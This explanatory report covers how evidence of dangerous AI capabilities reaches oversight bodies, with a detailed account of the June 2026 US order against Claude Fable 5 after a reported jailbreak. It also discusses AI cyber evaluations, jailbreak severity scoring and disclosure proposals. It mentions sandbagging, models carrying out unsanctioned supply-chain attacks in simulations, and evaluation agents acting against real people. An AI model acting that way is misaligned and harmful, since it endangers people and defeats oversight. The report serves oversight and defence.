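# Submitting evidence of dangerous AI capabilities to an oversight body before intervention

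## What it means to submit evidence before intervening

Submitting evidence before intervening means that whoever discovers that an AI model can do something harmful gives the evidence to an institution able to examine it before anyone holds back, restricts or withdraws the model. Suppose a tester at a security firm spends a week with an unreleased model, which breaks into a simulated company network and takes control of it without human help. The tester has the logs, a success rate and a contract with a confidentiality clause, and the launch is two weeks away. The tester has to decide whom to tell, and somebody has to decide whether to stop the launch before anyone else has looked at the logs.

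Something close to this happened in November 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the British government's testing body for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. From 10 to 13 November, it tested OpenAI's unreleased GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model took over the institute's hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, in all 12 runs. OpenAI launched the model later that month and rated it "Critical" for cyber capability. The Prime Minister had the findings before UK AISI published them on 1 December, according to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter protections against high-risk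 cyber requests.

A *dangerous capability* is something a model can do that could cause severe harm, such as helping to build a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. The *finder* is whoever first holds evidence of one. This could be an outside evaluator, as in the example, or the developer, an employee, a rival firm or a government. *Submission* means handing that evidence to an *oversight body*, an institution with the expertise, and sometimes the legal power, to examine it and to act or advise on it. *Intervention* is any step that limits the model because of the evidence. A developer can withhold the model or narrow access to it, and a regulator can demand a recall. A government can issue an order, as the US government did against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and one state could impose sanctions on another or even use force. A *provisional measure* is a limited,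 temporary restriction that applies while the oversight body checks the evidence.

Oversight bodies include UK AISI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Department of Commerce, both of which test frontier models, and the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, an early proposal for a reporting system, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) say that a government recipient should be able to keep information secret, understand it, bring resources and authority to its response, and respond impartially. They thought governments would have to develop this combination of abilities, and that a cyber agency might be the better recipient for some evidence and a biosecurity agency for other evidence.

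### Incident reports, publication and licences

Incident reporting starts from something that has gone wrong. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes adverse event systems as defining what people must report in terms of realised harm or other detrimental effects. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The tester has no such incident to report, because the only victim was simulated. The AI Incident Database, a public collection with more than 2,000 reports by 2024, would not have accepted the case either, because, as Kolt and colleagues point out, it covered tangible harms from deployed systems and left out anticipated risks and near misses. The distinction is sometimes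 unclear, though. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a governance index, has a separate criterion for whether official reporting covers near misses and "precursors of major risks", and a working attack in a test could count as a precursor.

Publishing evidence makes it available to everyone, including attackers. A checker most needs the page of the tester's notes that explains how to get the attack out of the model, but that page would also be valuable to a criminal. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly says that researchers in different countries share an interest in some work on assessing dangerous capabilities, but that methods for bringing out more of them could be sensitive to share.

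A developer that needs a licence may not proceed without permission, whatever the evidence shows. If the only safeguard is submitting evidence, the launch goes ahead unless somebody finds the danger and reports it to the oversight body. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) comes close to proposing a licensing rule. It suggests that regulators could halt development when tests reveal unacceptable danger, and also when the developer cannot justify the assumptions behind reassuring tests, even if there is no evidence of danger.

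### How testers establish a dangerous capability

Testers cannot let a model attack a real bank to see whether it would get in, so they list the ways a model could cause harm, design safe substitute tasks, and try hard to get the model to do them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes tests of this kind on an Anthropic model in spring 2026.

The *task* was a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which the institute estimated would take humans 20 hours. The model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, a *success rate* of 30%, and completed an average of 22 steps across all ten. With so few attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. The result is therefore good evidence that the model can do the task, but it does not reliably show how often the model would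 succeed.

*Elicitation* is the use of prompts, tools, training and repeated attempts to bring out what a model can do. Here the institute let each attempt run to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and the model was still improving at that limit. Weak elicitation makes a capable model look harmless. So does *sandbagging*, in which a model performs below its ability on a test, whether by itself or because its developer arranged it. A success is therefore stronger evidence than a failure, and the *Singapore Consensus* even holds that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

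A success rate also means little without a *comparator*. This can be a weaker model, a search engine or an unaided person given the same task, and it shows what the tested model adds. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model on the 32-step attack, averaged 16 steps. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, compares that model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Success rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones, but neither model solved any "Elite" challenges. If the older model had also scored 63% on the easy challenges, they would not have shown any improvement in Astra.

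Someone then has to set the *threshold*, the level of performance that triggers a response. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), writing about a government-led project, recommends a lower threshold for reporting a capability than for judging the risk unacceptable. Submission before intervention largely depends on that gap, because without it the evidence would arrive only when someone already had to act. Both thresholds are hard to set. *The Closing Window* (2026), which argues for mandatory reporting of capabilities to governments, concedes that benchmark results are hard to translate into levels of risk.

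Finally, the same model can give very different results with and without its *safeguards*, the measures that stop it from using or revealing a dangerous capability. These include training the model to refuse and adding classifiers, which are programs that detect and block forbidden requests and answers. *Pre-mitigation* results come from the model without its safeguards, and *post-mitigation* results from the model with them. For *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI switched off the cyber classifiers to measure what the model attempts when nothing intervenes. Testing without safeguards is useful because they can fail. A *jailbreak* is a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful tasks. Thieves who copied the model could also remove its safeguards altogether.

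### Three claims that need different evidence

A finder may want to claim that the model has the capability, that its safeguards fail, or that harm is likely. People easily move from one claim to the next, but a file that supports one may contain no evidence about the others.

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) measured the first two separately, using models that are now old. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both correctly answered 70–75% of a set of questions on hazardous chemistry. When the researchers rewrote the questions as realistic requests from someone building a chemical weapon, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. So although the two models had about the same knowledge, GPT-4o needed stronger refusals, while o1 mainly needed good security for the model itself. Bowen and colleagues present this only as a demonstration. They had no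 access to versions without safeguards, and they used questions mild enough to get past the filters.

The Zero Energy test is strong evidence of capability. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved the network in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did, although nobody had planted a way in. The test doesn't show whether the safeguards fail, since the institute had disabled them. It is limited evidence of harm, because the simulation lacked a security team watching the network, one of the usual Windows protections, cloud services and real users, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). A misconfigured router also let the models start closer to their target than the designers intended. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes the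 institute as saying that a real attacker would need to "obtain initial access" and then avoid or outpace the defenders.

None of this makes harm unlikely. One successful run cost an estimated $50 in model usage. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), declined to treat the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. That judgement relies on the NCSC's knowledge of British companies' security as well as on evidence about the model, so a tester with only the logs could not have made it.

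### Why the order matters

In the router case, UK AISI found the fault, published it and plans to correct it. If a rival firm had built the same network with the same fault, and had used the "12 out of 12" result to persuade a government to ban the model, the ban would have rested on a test that gave the model a head start, and nobody outside the firm could have noticed. Customers would have lost a product, and defenders would have lost a tool, since the skills that break into networks also help people secure them. People would also have been more sceptical of the next warning, which might have been sound. The easiest protection against all this is to have the evidence examined by someone with no stake in the answer. That has to happen before any ban, because a government that has publicly banned a model has a stake too.

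But submitting evidence first delays intervention. The law firm Wiggin, summarising an international report on AI safety, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers can act quickly on limited evidence and perhaps inhibit innovation, or wait for enough evidence and intervene too late. If the dangerous model is already on sale, restricting it would give defenders some months to patch their systems before open-weight models, which anyone can download, catch up. Haigh, citing UK AISI's reporting, puts that lag at four to six months, so an oversight body that spends three months reviewing the evidence uses up at least half of that time. The problem is worse if the dangerous model is itself open-weight, because no order can retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

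The file is also dangerous. Criminals could intercept it, and Kolt and colleagues add that the intended recipient could misuse it. A government that learns how to make a model break into hardened networks gains a method of attack as well as a warning. The NCSC, which reviewed the design of Zero Energy, is part of GCHQ, a British intelligence agency. I am not accusing the NCSC of misuse, but a finder in another country would certainly consider that connection. A legal duty to hand over results may also lead some developers to test less rigorously so that they have less to hand over.

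Checking evidence of a dangerous capability can also do harm. UK AISI reported in August 2026 that agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, using internet access that the testers had given them for realism. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute then paused its highest-risk cyber tests and could not resume most of its evaluation work until around the start of October. Anyone who submitted evidence of a cyber capability in those weeks would have found the institute able to do only part of its usual testing.

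How these considerations balance depends on the odds and the stakes in each case. The argument for submitting first is strongest while the model is unreleased, because waiting costs the developer some sales but exposes few other people to harm. It is weakest when an attack is under way or a developer is about to publish a model's weights. For the tester in the example, the sensible course is to submit the evidence now and ask for a short provisional hold on the launch while someone competent reads the logs.

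### What gets in the way of checking

Much of the evidence is proprietary. The developer owns the model, and an oversight body that cannot run it has to rely on the developer's own account. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports in September 2026 that the two companies would not give UK AISI access to test their new models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did reach the institute in November, but a body that tests only what companies agree to lend it cannot count on having the model when it receives evidence about it.

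Evidence can also be *contested*, meaning that informed people disagree about what it shows. Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from general release because it considered the model too powerful, and not everyone accepted that reason. *That Mythos moment*, an account of the dispute by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, records that governments wanted independent verification. UK AISI's role was to establish whether the model was a real step up from earlier ones, leaving aside Anthropic's motives. It could do this because it had run the same kinds of tests on AI models since 2023.

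Some results are *hard to reproduce*. In UK AISI's first evaluation, Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May the institute tested a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the model under the same name, and it succeeded in 6 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The newer version also solved a second network that the first had failed to solve, so it was probably better. The doubled success rate alone would not have shown this, because two equally able models given ten attempts each would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time.

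## The US order against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 about a day after officials heard of a way around its safeguards. The government had never before limited the release of a frontier model. Most of the publicly described checking took place over the following two and a half weeks.

Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public, with classifiers and other safeguards meant to stop users from accessing hacking capabilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell openly.

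### From release to suspension

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and is a Glasswing partner. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon researchers found a jailbreak while stress-testing Fable 5, and that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call that White House officials had arranged for another purpose. The officials urged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. This account comes from two unnamed people familiar with Amazon, and other accounts contradict parts of it. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Financial Times report that Jassy spoke to officials on Friday and raised general worries about frontier models. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that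 at least five other companies also called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning.

An official told Axios that the administration spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no further details. At 5:21 p.m. a letter arrived from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world could use either model. US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the rule also covered Anthropic's foreign staff.

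Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had suspended both models for everyone. Lutnick seems to have wanted this. In a Wall Street Journal account that thezvi quotes, he answered "That's the point" when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told him that evening that the order meant the model could not stay available.

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday. Herrera and Nolan understood that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday 16 June, with the controls still in place. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter of 30 June, which withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July.

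### The evidence on 12 June

That night, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak, and that the letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic also wrote that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the order. It already knew about the bypass because Amazon had told it about the finding, but the government had not officially stated which evidence it was relying on or what the security concern was.

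Anthropic said that the demonstration it had seen identified a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. On 12 June, the only support for this was Anthropic's own statement. The statement also omitted that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which Anthropic reported in a later post, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

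The government published neither its letter nor any technical assessment. Its fullest named account was a post on X the next day by David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had reported the jailbreak, that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks presented this as what he believed after talking with people inside and outside government, so his account is second-hand.

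An anonymous senior administration official made the charge of "recklessness" to Fox Business. Its report, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, also includes denials from an anonymous source close to Anthropic, who said the company had never refused to fix anything and had received no details to act on. According to Fox Business, officials also claimed that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. If true, that would be far more serious than a few known bugs, but the report offers no evidence for it beyond the officials' word.

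The two sides also disagree about the launch. Anthropic told Axios that the government had explicitly approved the release of Fable 5 (*They screwed us*, 2026). A source close to the company had earlier made a much weaker claim, that Anthropic gave notice several times and nobody objected. Officials complained that Anthropic released the model knowing a jailbreak was possible. Anthropic had acknowledged that possibility at launch, saying that no developer can yet make a model impossible to jailbreak.

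Amazon had the best evidence but has said almost nothing. Its spokesperson told reporters that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. Apart from Anthropic's account, the main first-hand description of the report comes from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who received a copy from Anthropic. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws, and that turning the model's output into test scripts took several manual steps. She considers this ordinary defensive work and denies that it was a bypass.

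Anthropic chose to consult Moussouris, which is a reason for some caution about her account. But she co-wrote the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that the administration responded by calling the researcher Anthropic had consulted a "radical Democrat", which does not address her description of the report.

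On Sunday 14 June a group of security leaders asked Lutnick to lift the controls and to assess AI risks openly in future. According to SC Media, Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, led the group. The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that GPT-5.5, other Claude models and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi could do what the report described. They use such models at work, so their letter is useful evidence about what the alternatives can do. It is weaker evidence about the report, which Moussouris acknowledged her colleagues had not yet read.

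### Whether CAISI or the NSA examined the report first

No public account shows that either did. The reconstructions by Axios and by Herrera and Nolan describe many telephone calls, but neither mentions a technical review between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and Lutnick's letter. Anthropic says that the US government and UK AISI helped attack Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, so some officials already knew the model, but that work came before Amazon's discovery.

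The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, may have decided earlier. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Trust had broken down over the growing list of organisations with access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of links to China.

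CAISI is part of Lutnick's department and would have been the obvious body to ask. It might have looked at the report without disclosing it, since officials had reportedly told it days earlier to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

On 18 June, four members of Congress wrote to Lutnick asking him to explain the technical evaluations behind the order and say who had prepared them (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether the department had tested other models against the same standard, and whether it had shown Anthropic the facts and let it respond. They understood the order to rest on a rule about exports that might serve foreign military intelligence. Such a rule concerns who might use a product, which may partly explain why nobody first compared Fable 5 with its competitors. CAISI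 or the NSA may have done a quick private review on the Friday, but more probably no technical body tested the claim before the government acted on it.

### What the later tests found

Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon over the following two weeks and published its findings on 30 June. It had given the same problems to less capable models, and some of them found the flaws that Fable 5 had found, among them Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8. Every model that Anthropic tried, including GPT-5.4 and the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single exploit demonstration.

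These retests provide the comparison that was missing from the public argument on 12 June, and they make it hard to maintain that the report showed a special danger. However, Anthropic ran them while it had a great deal of money at stake in the question, and it did not publish the test material. The retests also cover only the problems that Amazon had set, so they don't show what the same bypass would have produced on harder ones.

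thezvi, who thinks that no jailbreak took place, nevertheless describes an experiment that could prove him wrong. Take real, unpatched software in which Mythos found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Ask someone who doesn't know where the flaw is to attack the software through Fable 5, using the reported technique, and compare the result with attempts that use the weaker models. Any difference is what the bypass adds. Anthropic asserts that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but the retests it describes do not include this harder comparison.

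Anthropic says the technique worked because the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block many harmless requests, letting through only those that look very clearly safe. It calls the blocked but probably harmless requests a *safety margin*, and made this margin unusually wide for Fable 5. A jailbreak can get requests in the margin past the classifiers without getting dangerous ones through, and Anthropic thinks that is what happened here.

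Even so, Anthropic trained a new classifier against the technique and reports that it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but does not give the number of attempts. The classifier also blocks innocent requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and Anthropic does not say how much more often. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 instead. Since Opus 4.8 was among the models that found the same vulnerabilities in the retests, the new classifier may do little to keep an attacker from getting this help. It did address the government's complaint that a known hole remained open.

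Anthropic also writes that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic reports only this general opinion, and attributes no conclusion to CAISI about Amazon's report or the weaker models. If Anthropic has described it fairly, that opinion weakens the case for the order, because the old safeguards were in place on 12 June.

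### Four criteria for scoring a jailbreak

The confusion arose partly because "jailbreak" can mean anything from a trivial slip to the loss of every protection. On 30 June Anthropic proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria, and said it was drafting the system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

*Capability gain* is how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than with tools already available, including weaker AI models. *Breadth* is the number of different offensive tasks on which the same technique works. *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack. *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

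In a fuller draft from early July, Anthropic adds up the four scores and converts the sum into a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the level if they think the rubric underestimates the risk, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated informational. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a famous flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021 would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

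In Anthropic's retests, the reported bypass gave no capability gain, so it would count as informational and the other three criteria would not need scoring. If it opened the full abilities of Mythos, as officials claimed, the gain could be close to the maximum and those criteria would matter. Breadth would probably be low to middling, since the technique worked on several pieces of code but yielded only one exploit demonstration. The manual steps that Moussouris describes would lower the score for ease of weaponization. Discoverability looks high, because Amazon's researchers needed at most two days after the launch to find the bypass, and five other companies may have found something similar. To reassure officials, Amodei and his colleagues told them that the jailbreak was relatively simple, but simplicity by itself raises the discoverability score.

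Nearly the whole dispute was about capability gain, which testers can measure. The draft is less clear about what they should measure. If they count only what the finder has demonstrated, a serious jailbreak tested on easy problems scores zero, and a finder would have to carry out something close to a real attack to be taken seriously. Assessors can correct for this by raising the level, but that brings back the discretion the scale was meant to limit. It also matters that Anthropic wrote the draft just after a dispute in which the rule about zero gain would have cleared the company.

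On its page, Anthropic calls the scale an "early draft" that it hopes to turn into an agreed standard with its partners. The company also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5.

### Acting at once or examining first

The case for acting at once rests on what officials knew that Friday. Anthropic had spent months telling them that Mythos could break into systems better than almost any human expert. Only safeguards separated that model from Fable 5's users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions by Anthropic's own account. Two days after launch, a company with strong financial reasons to protect Anthropic reported a way to bypass those safeguards. Nobody knew how extensive the vulnerability was, and others might have found it too. A developer can restore a model after a shutdown, but an attack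 on a bank can do irreversible damage.

From this point of view, it doesn't matter that the examples in Amazon's report were easy. thezvi states the argument well before rejecting it: if a bear gets out of its cage and eats two flowers, the escape is what matters. An administration official similarly told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they fell short of the level Mythos had set. Even thezvi thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when asked and argued afterwards.

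The case for a few days' joint examination is that the most important test was quick and inexpensive. Anthropic says that by Friday evening it had confirmed that GPT-5.5 could do the same work. CAISI could have run Amazon's problems on half a dozen public models and reported within days that all of them succeeded. In the same week, Amazon's researchers could have tried their technique on harder targets with Anthropic's engineers present. If that had failed too, the emergency would have been over before the government committed itself publicly. The order made independent checking harder because it barred foreigners, including UK AISI's testers, and Britain asked for an exemption but did not get one.

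Whether such a finding would have changed the decision depends on why the government acted. Anthropic's engineers were in Washington within two days, but the controls stayed for another two weeks. Some of the delay arose because lifting an order is harder than not issuing one. But officials complained largely about Anthropic's attitude and its release of Fable 5 before the government had set up the clearinghouse planned in a 2 June executive order. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* cites an unnamed source who described Chinese access as a further motive, although Anthropic says the White House never raised it when they discussed the jailbreak. A few days of testing would very likely have prevented or shortened the order if Amazon's report was the reason for it, but better evidence about the bypass would have made less difference if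 the report mainly gave the government an occasion to act on other concerns.

Neither argument required the order Lutnick issued. A hold of several days on Fable 5 alone, with a date for review, would have dealt with the danger officials described and given CAISI time to run the comparison. The bypass was no reason to withdraw Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to get around and was available only to selected partners, many of whom were using it to fix their own software. If the government distrusted some of those partners, it could have asked Anthropic to remove them, as it had done with a telecoms company a few weeks earlier.

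## Deciding when to submit, and who may do it

Amazon's finding reached the US government two days after Claude Fable 5 went on sale, too late for anyone to examine the bypass before the public could use the model. Finders can submit evidence earlier, while a model is still in training or waiting for release, but that evidence is usually weaker because testers have had less time. Any system for submitting evidence therefore needs a trigger, a rule about how much the finder must know before submitting it.

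### Possible triggers

The strictest trigger is to submit evidence only once the model has clearly crossed a set threshold. OpenAI sets such thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, and calls the highest one for hacking "Critical". According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical if it can find unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems by itself, or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. This trigger should cause few false alarms, but it takes the longest to satisfy. OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level and began rolling it out two days later, so an oversight body that first heard of the danger that day would have had two days to examine the evidence before the rollout began.

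OpenAI had warned on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level. This weaker trigger gave 27 days' notice of the rollout instead of two. Its drawback is that some models that meet it will turn out to lack the capability. If the *Singapore Consensus* is right that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, the trigger, taken literally, would cover every model. OpenAI avoided that problem by also requiring positive evidence, which came from preliminary tests showing performance strong enough to make the Critical level a real possibility.

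A finder could also submit at the first early sign, such as a jump in hacking scores halfway through training. For *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) interviewed 66 experts, and several wanted governments to eventually monitor small gains continuously. Small gains can add up to a dangerous capability even if no single one looks alarming. Reporting early signs could give months of warning, but almost every new model is better than the last at something, so most of these reports would be false alarms.

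A serious safeguard failure leaves the least time to act if the model is already on sale, since attackers may have found the same weakness. Such failures could also produce the most reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, mention a study by one of them in which combining simple, publicly known methods produced dozens or even hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two of the four models tested. An oversight body that examined each one separately would have little time for other work, so it would need a filter, such as the capability-gain criterion in Anthropic's draft scale.

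How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what each one costs. If early warning of a real danger is worth *V* to defenders, and handling one report costs *C*, then a report is worth sending when the probability *p* that the danger is real satisfies *pV* > *C*. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that a US office receiving 100 to 1,000 reports a year would need about $8 million annually, or between $8,000 and $80,000 per report. If early warning is worth $10 million, even a report that costs $80,000 is worth handling when the danger has more than a 0.8% chance of being real. The true break-even probability is higher, because this estimate leaves out follow-up work by other agencies and the risk of a leak, but it is still far below the confidence needed to justify withdrawing a product. A sensible rule would have the finder send a short notice at the first sign of danger, and the full evidence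 once strong results make it impossible to rule out that the capability threshold has been reached.

### Coordinated disclosure and responsible reporting

O'Brien and colleagues borrowed their plan from cybersecurity, where someone who discovers a flaw in a program tells its maker privately and allows time for a fix before the flaw becomes public. In their hypothetical example, a developer tests a model partway through training and discovers that it has become much better at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

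The developer is the finder here, and it reports directly to a *coordinator*, a government office that collects evidence from all finders. An outside finder would tell both the developer and the coordinator. The coordinator's staff have to recognise what kind of danger a report describes and know which agency handles it, but they don't need to judge every danger themselves.

The next step is *triage*, sorting reports by urgency and sending them on. O'Brien and colleagues wanted a common scale modelled on one that the US cyber agency CISA uses for software flaws. Its categories run from "Track" to "Act". They warned that finders and officials would first have to agree on what the labels meant, since one person might call a danger "high" at 10 expected deaths and another only at 1,000. In the invented case, the coordinator passes the report to CISA.

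CISA is one of the *defenders*, the organisations able to reduce the harm. In other cases, defenders could be health agencies, cloud providers or companies that make DNA to order. CISA checks the developer's test for itself, finds the result alarming and takes it to the National Security Council. The developer tightens security around the model and restricts its use without waiting for CISA to finish.

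In the longer-term *response*, federal agencies and the developer use the model to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure so operators can fix them. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model and attacks, with little effect.

The plan works only if attackers don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. Haigh estimates that open-weight models are only four to six months behind, so real defenders might have a third to a half of the time that CISA gets in the invented case.

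The responsible reporting system that Kolt and colleagues proposed in the same year relies more on regular reports than on alarms. Developers would tell governments about their training runs, test results, near misses and safeguards. Other developers and independent experts would receive only the parts about risks and how to reduce them, and developers that didn't contribute information would be excluded. Developers could also pay a deposit to show commitment and get it back gradually as they reported in good faith. Kolt and colleagues left open whether reports should be due a set number of days before release or when a model reached some threshold. They explain better why companies would take part, while O'Brien and colleagues say more about what happens once a report arrives.

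Both proposals are now historical. They built on President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Some parts of the proposals exist. CAISI and UK AISI can test models, and Anthropic's draft severity scale rates jailbreaks roughly as the triage scale would have rated capabilities. Since July 2026, people have been able to report AI flaws to CERT/CC through FLARE-AI, a tool built by researchers at several American universities. CERT/CC has coordinated the repair of software vulnerabilities since 1988. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call FLARE-AI early-stage and note that it depends on developers choosing to respond.

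The central office did not yet exist in mid-July 2026, although the executive order of 2 June had planned a clearinghouse. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026), a former US defence official, called the dispute over Fable 5 a "pickup game" in which government and industry made up the rules as they went along. Hersman proposed a new centre with security-cleared staff, where companies and intelligence agencies could exchange secret information. It would start with biological and other weapons of mass destruction, because the channels for cyber threats are already better developed.

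### What developers promise to tell governments

Without a general duty to report, disclosure depends largely on what companies have promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria. One criterion was whether a company commits to sharing information with governments and other developers, and seven of the 12 scored 25% or less on it.

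Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 did best, at 90% each. Anthropic wrote that it "will notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protections than its second safety level. This is a firm promise tied to a definite event, but Anthropic decides when the event has happened. The wording predates February 2026, when Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version.

Google DeepMind scored 50%. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades developers' safety practices, quotes the company in its company-by-company review as saying it would "aim to share" relevant information with appropriate authorities if a model reached a critical level and posed an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". Under this wording, a company that believes its safeguards are good enough has no reason to tell anyone, even though those safeguards may be what an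 outsider most needs to check.

Companies can also weaken their commitments. In February 2025, xAI's policy committed it to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but by August the company had changed the wording to "may notify". OpenAI scored 10% because it mentioned working with governments but not what it would tell them.

These scores measure what companies have written, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that practice may differ. OpenAI scored low but did tell the US administration about Astra. Without a written commitment, though, an oversight body cannot rely on a company to report, and a finder inside the company has no promise to cite.

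Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also signed an agreement in 2025 to share information with each other on three subjects: flaws that could undermine safety or security, attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The third covers much of the evidence discussed in this report. However, the Future of Life Institute could find no clear details of how companies were using the agreement, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still asking for that information in August 2026. A warning through the Forum also goes to competitors, who may be able to fix the same problem in their own models but cannot order anyone else to do so.

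### Mythos Preview, Astra and the notice to Australia

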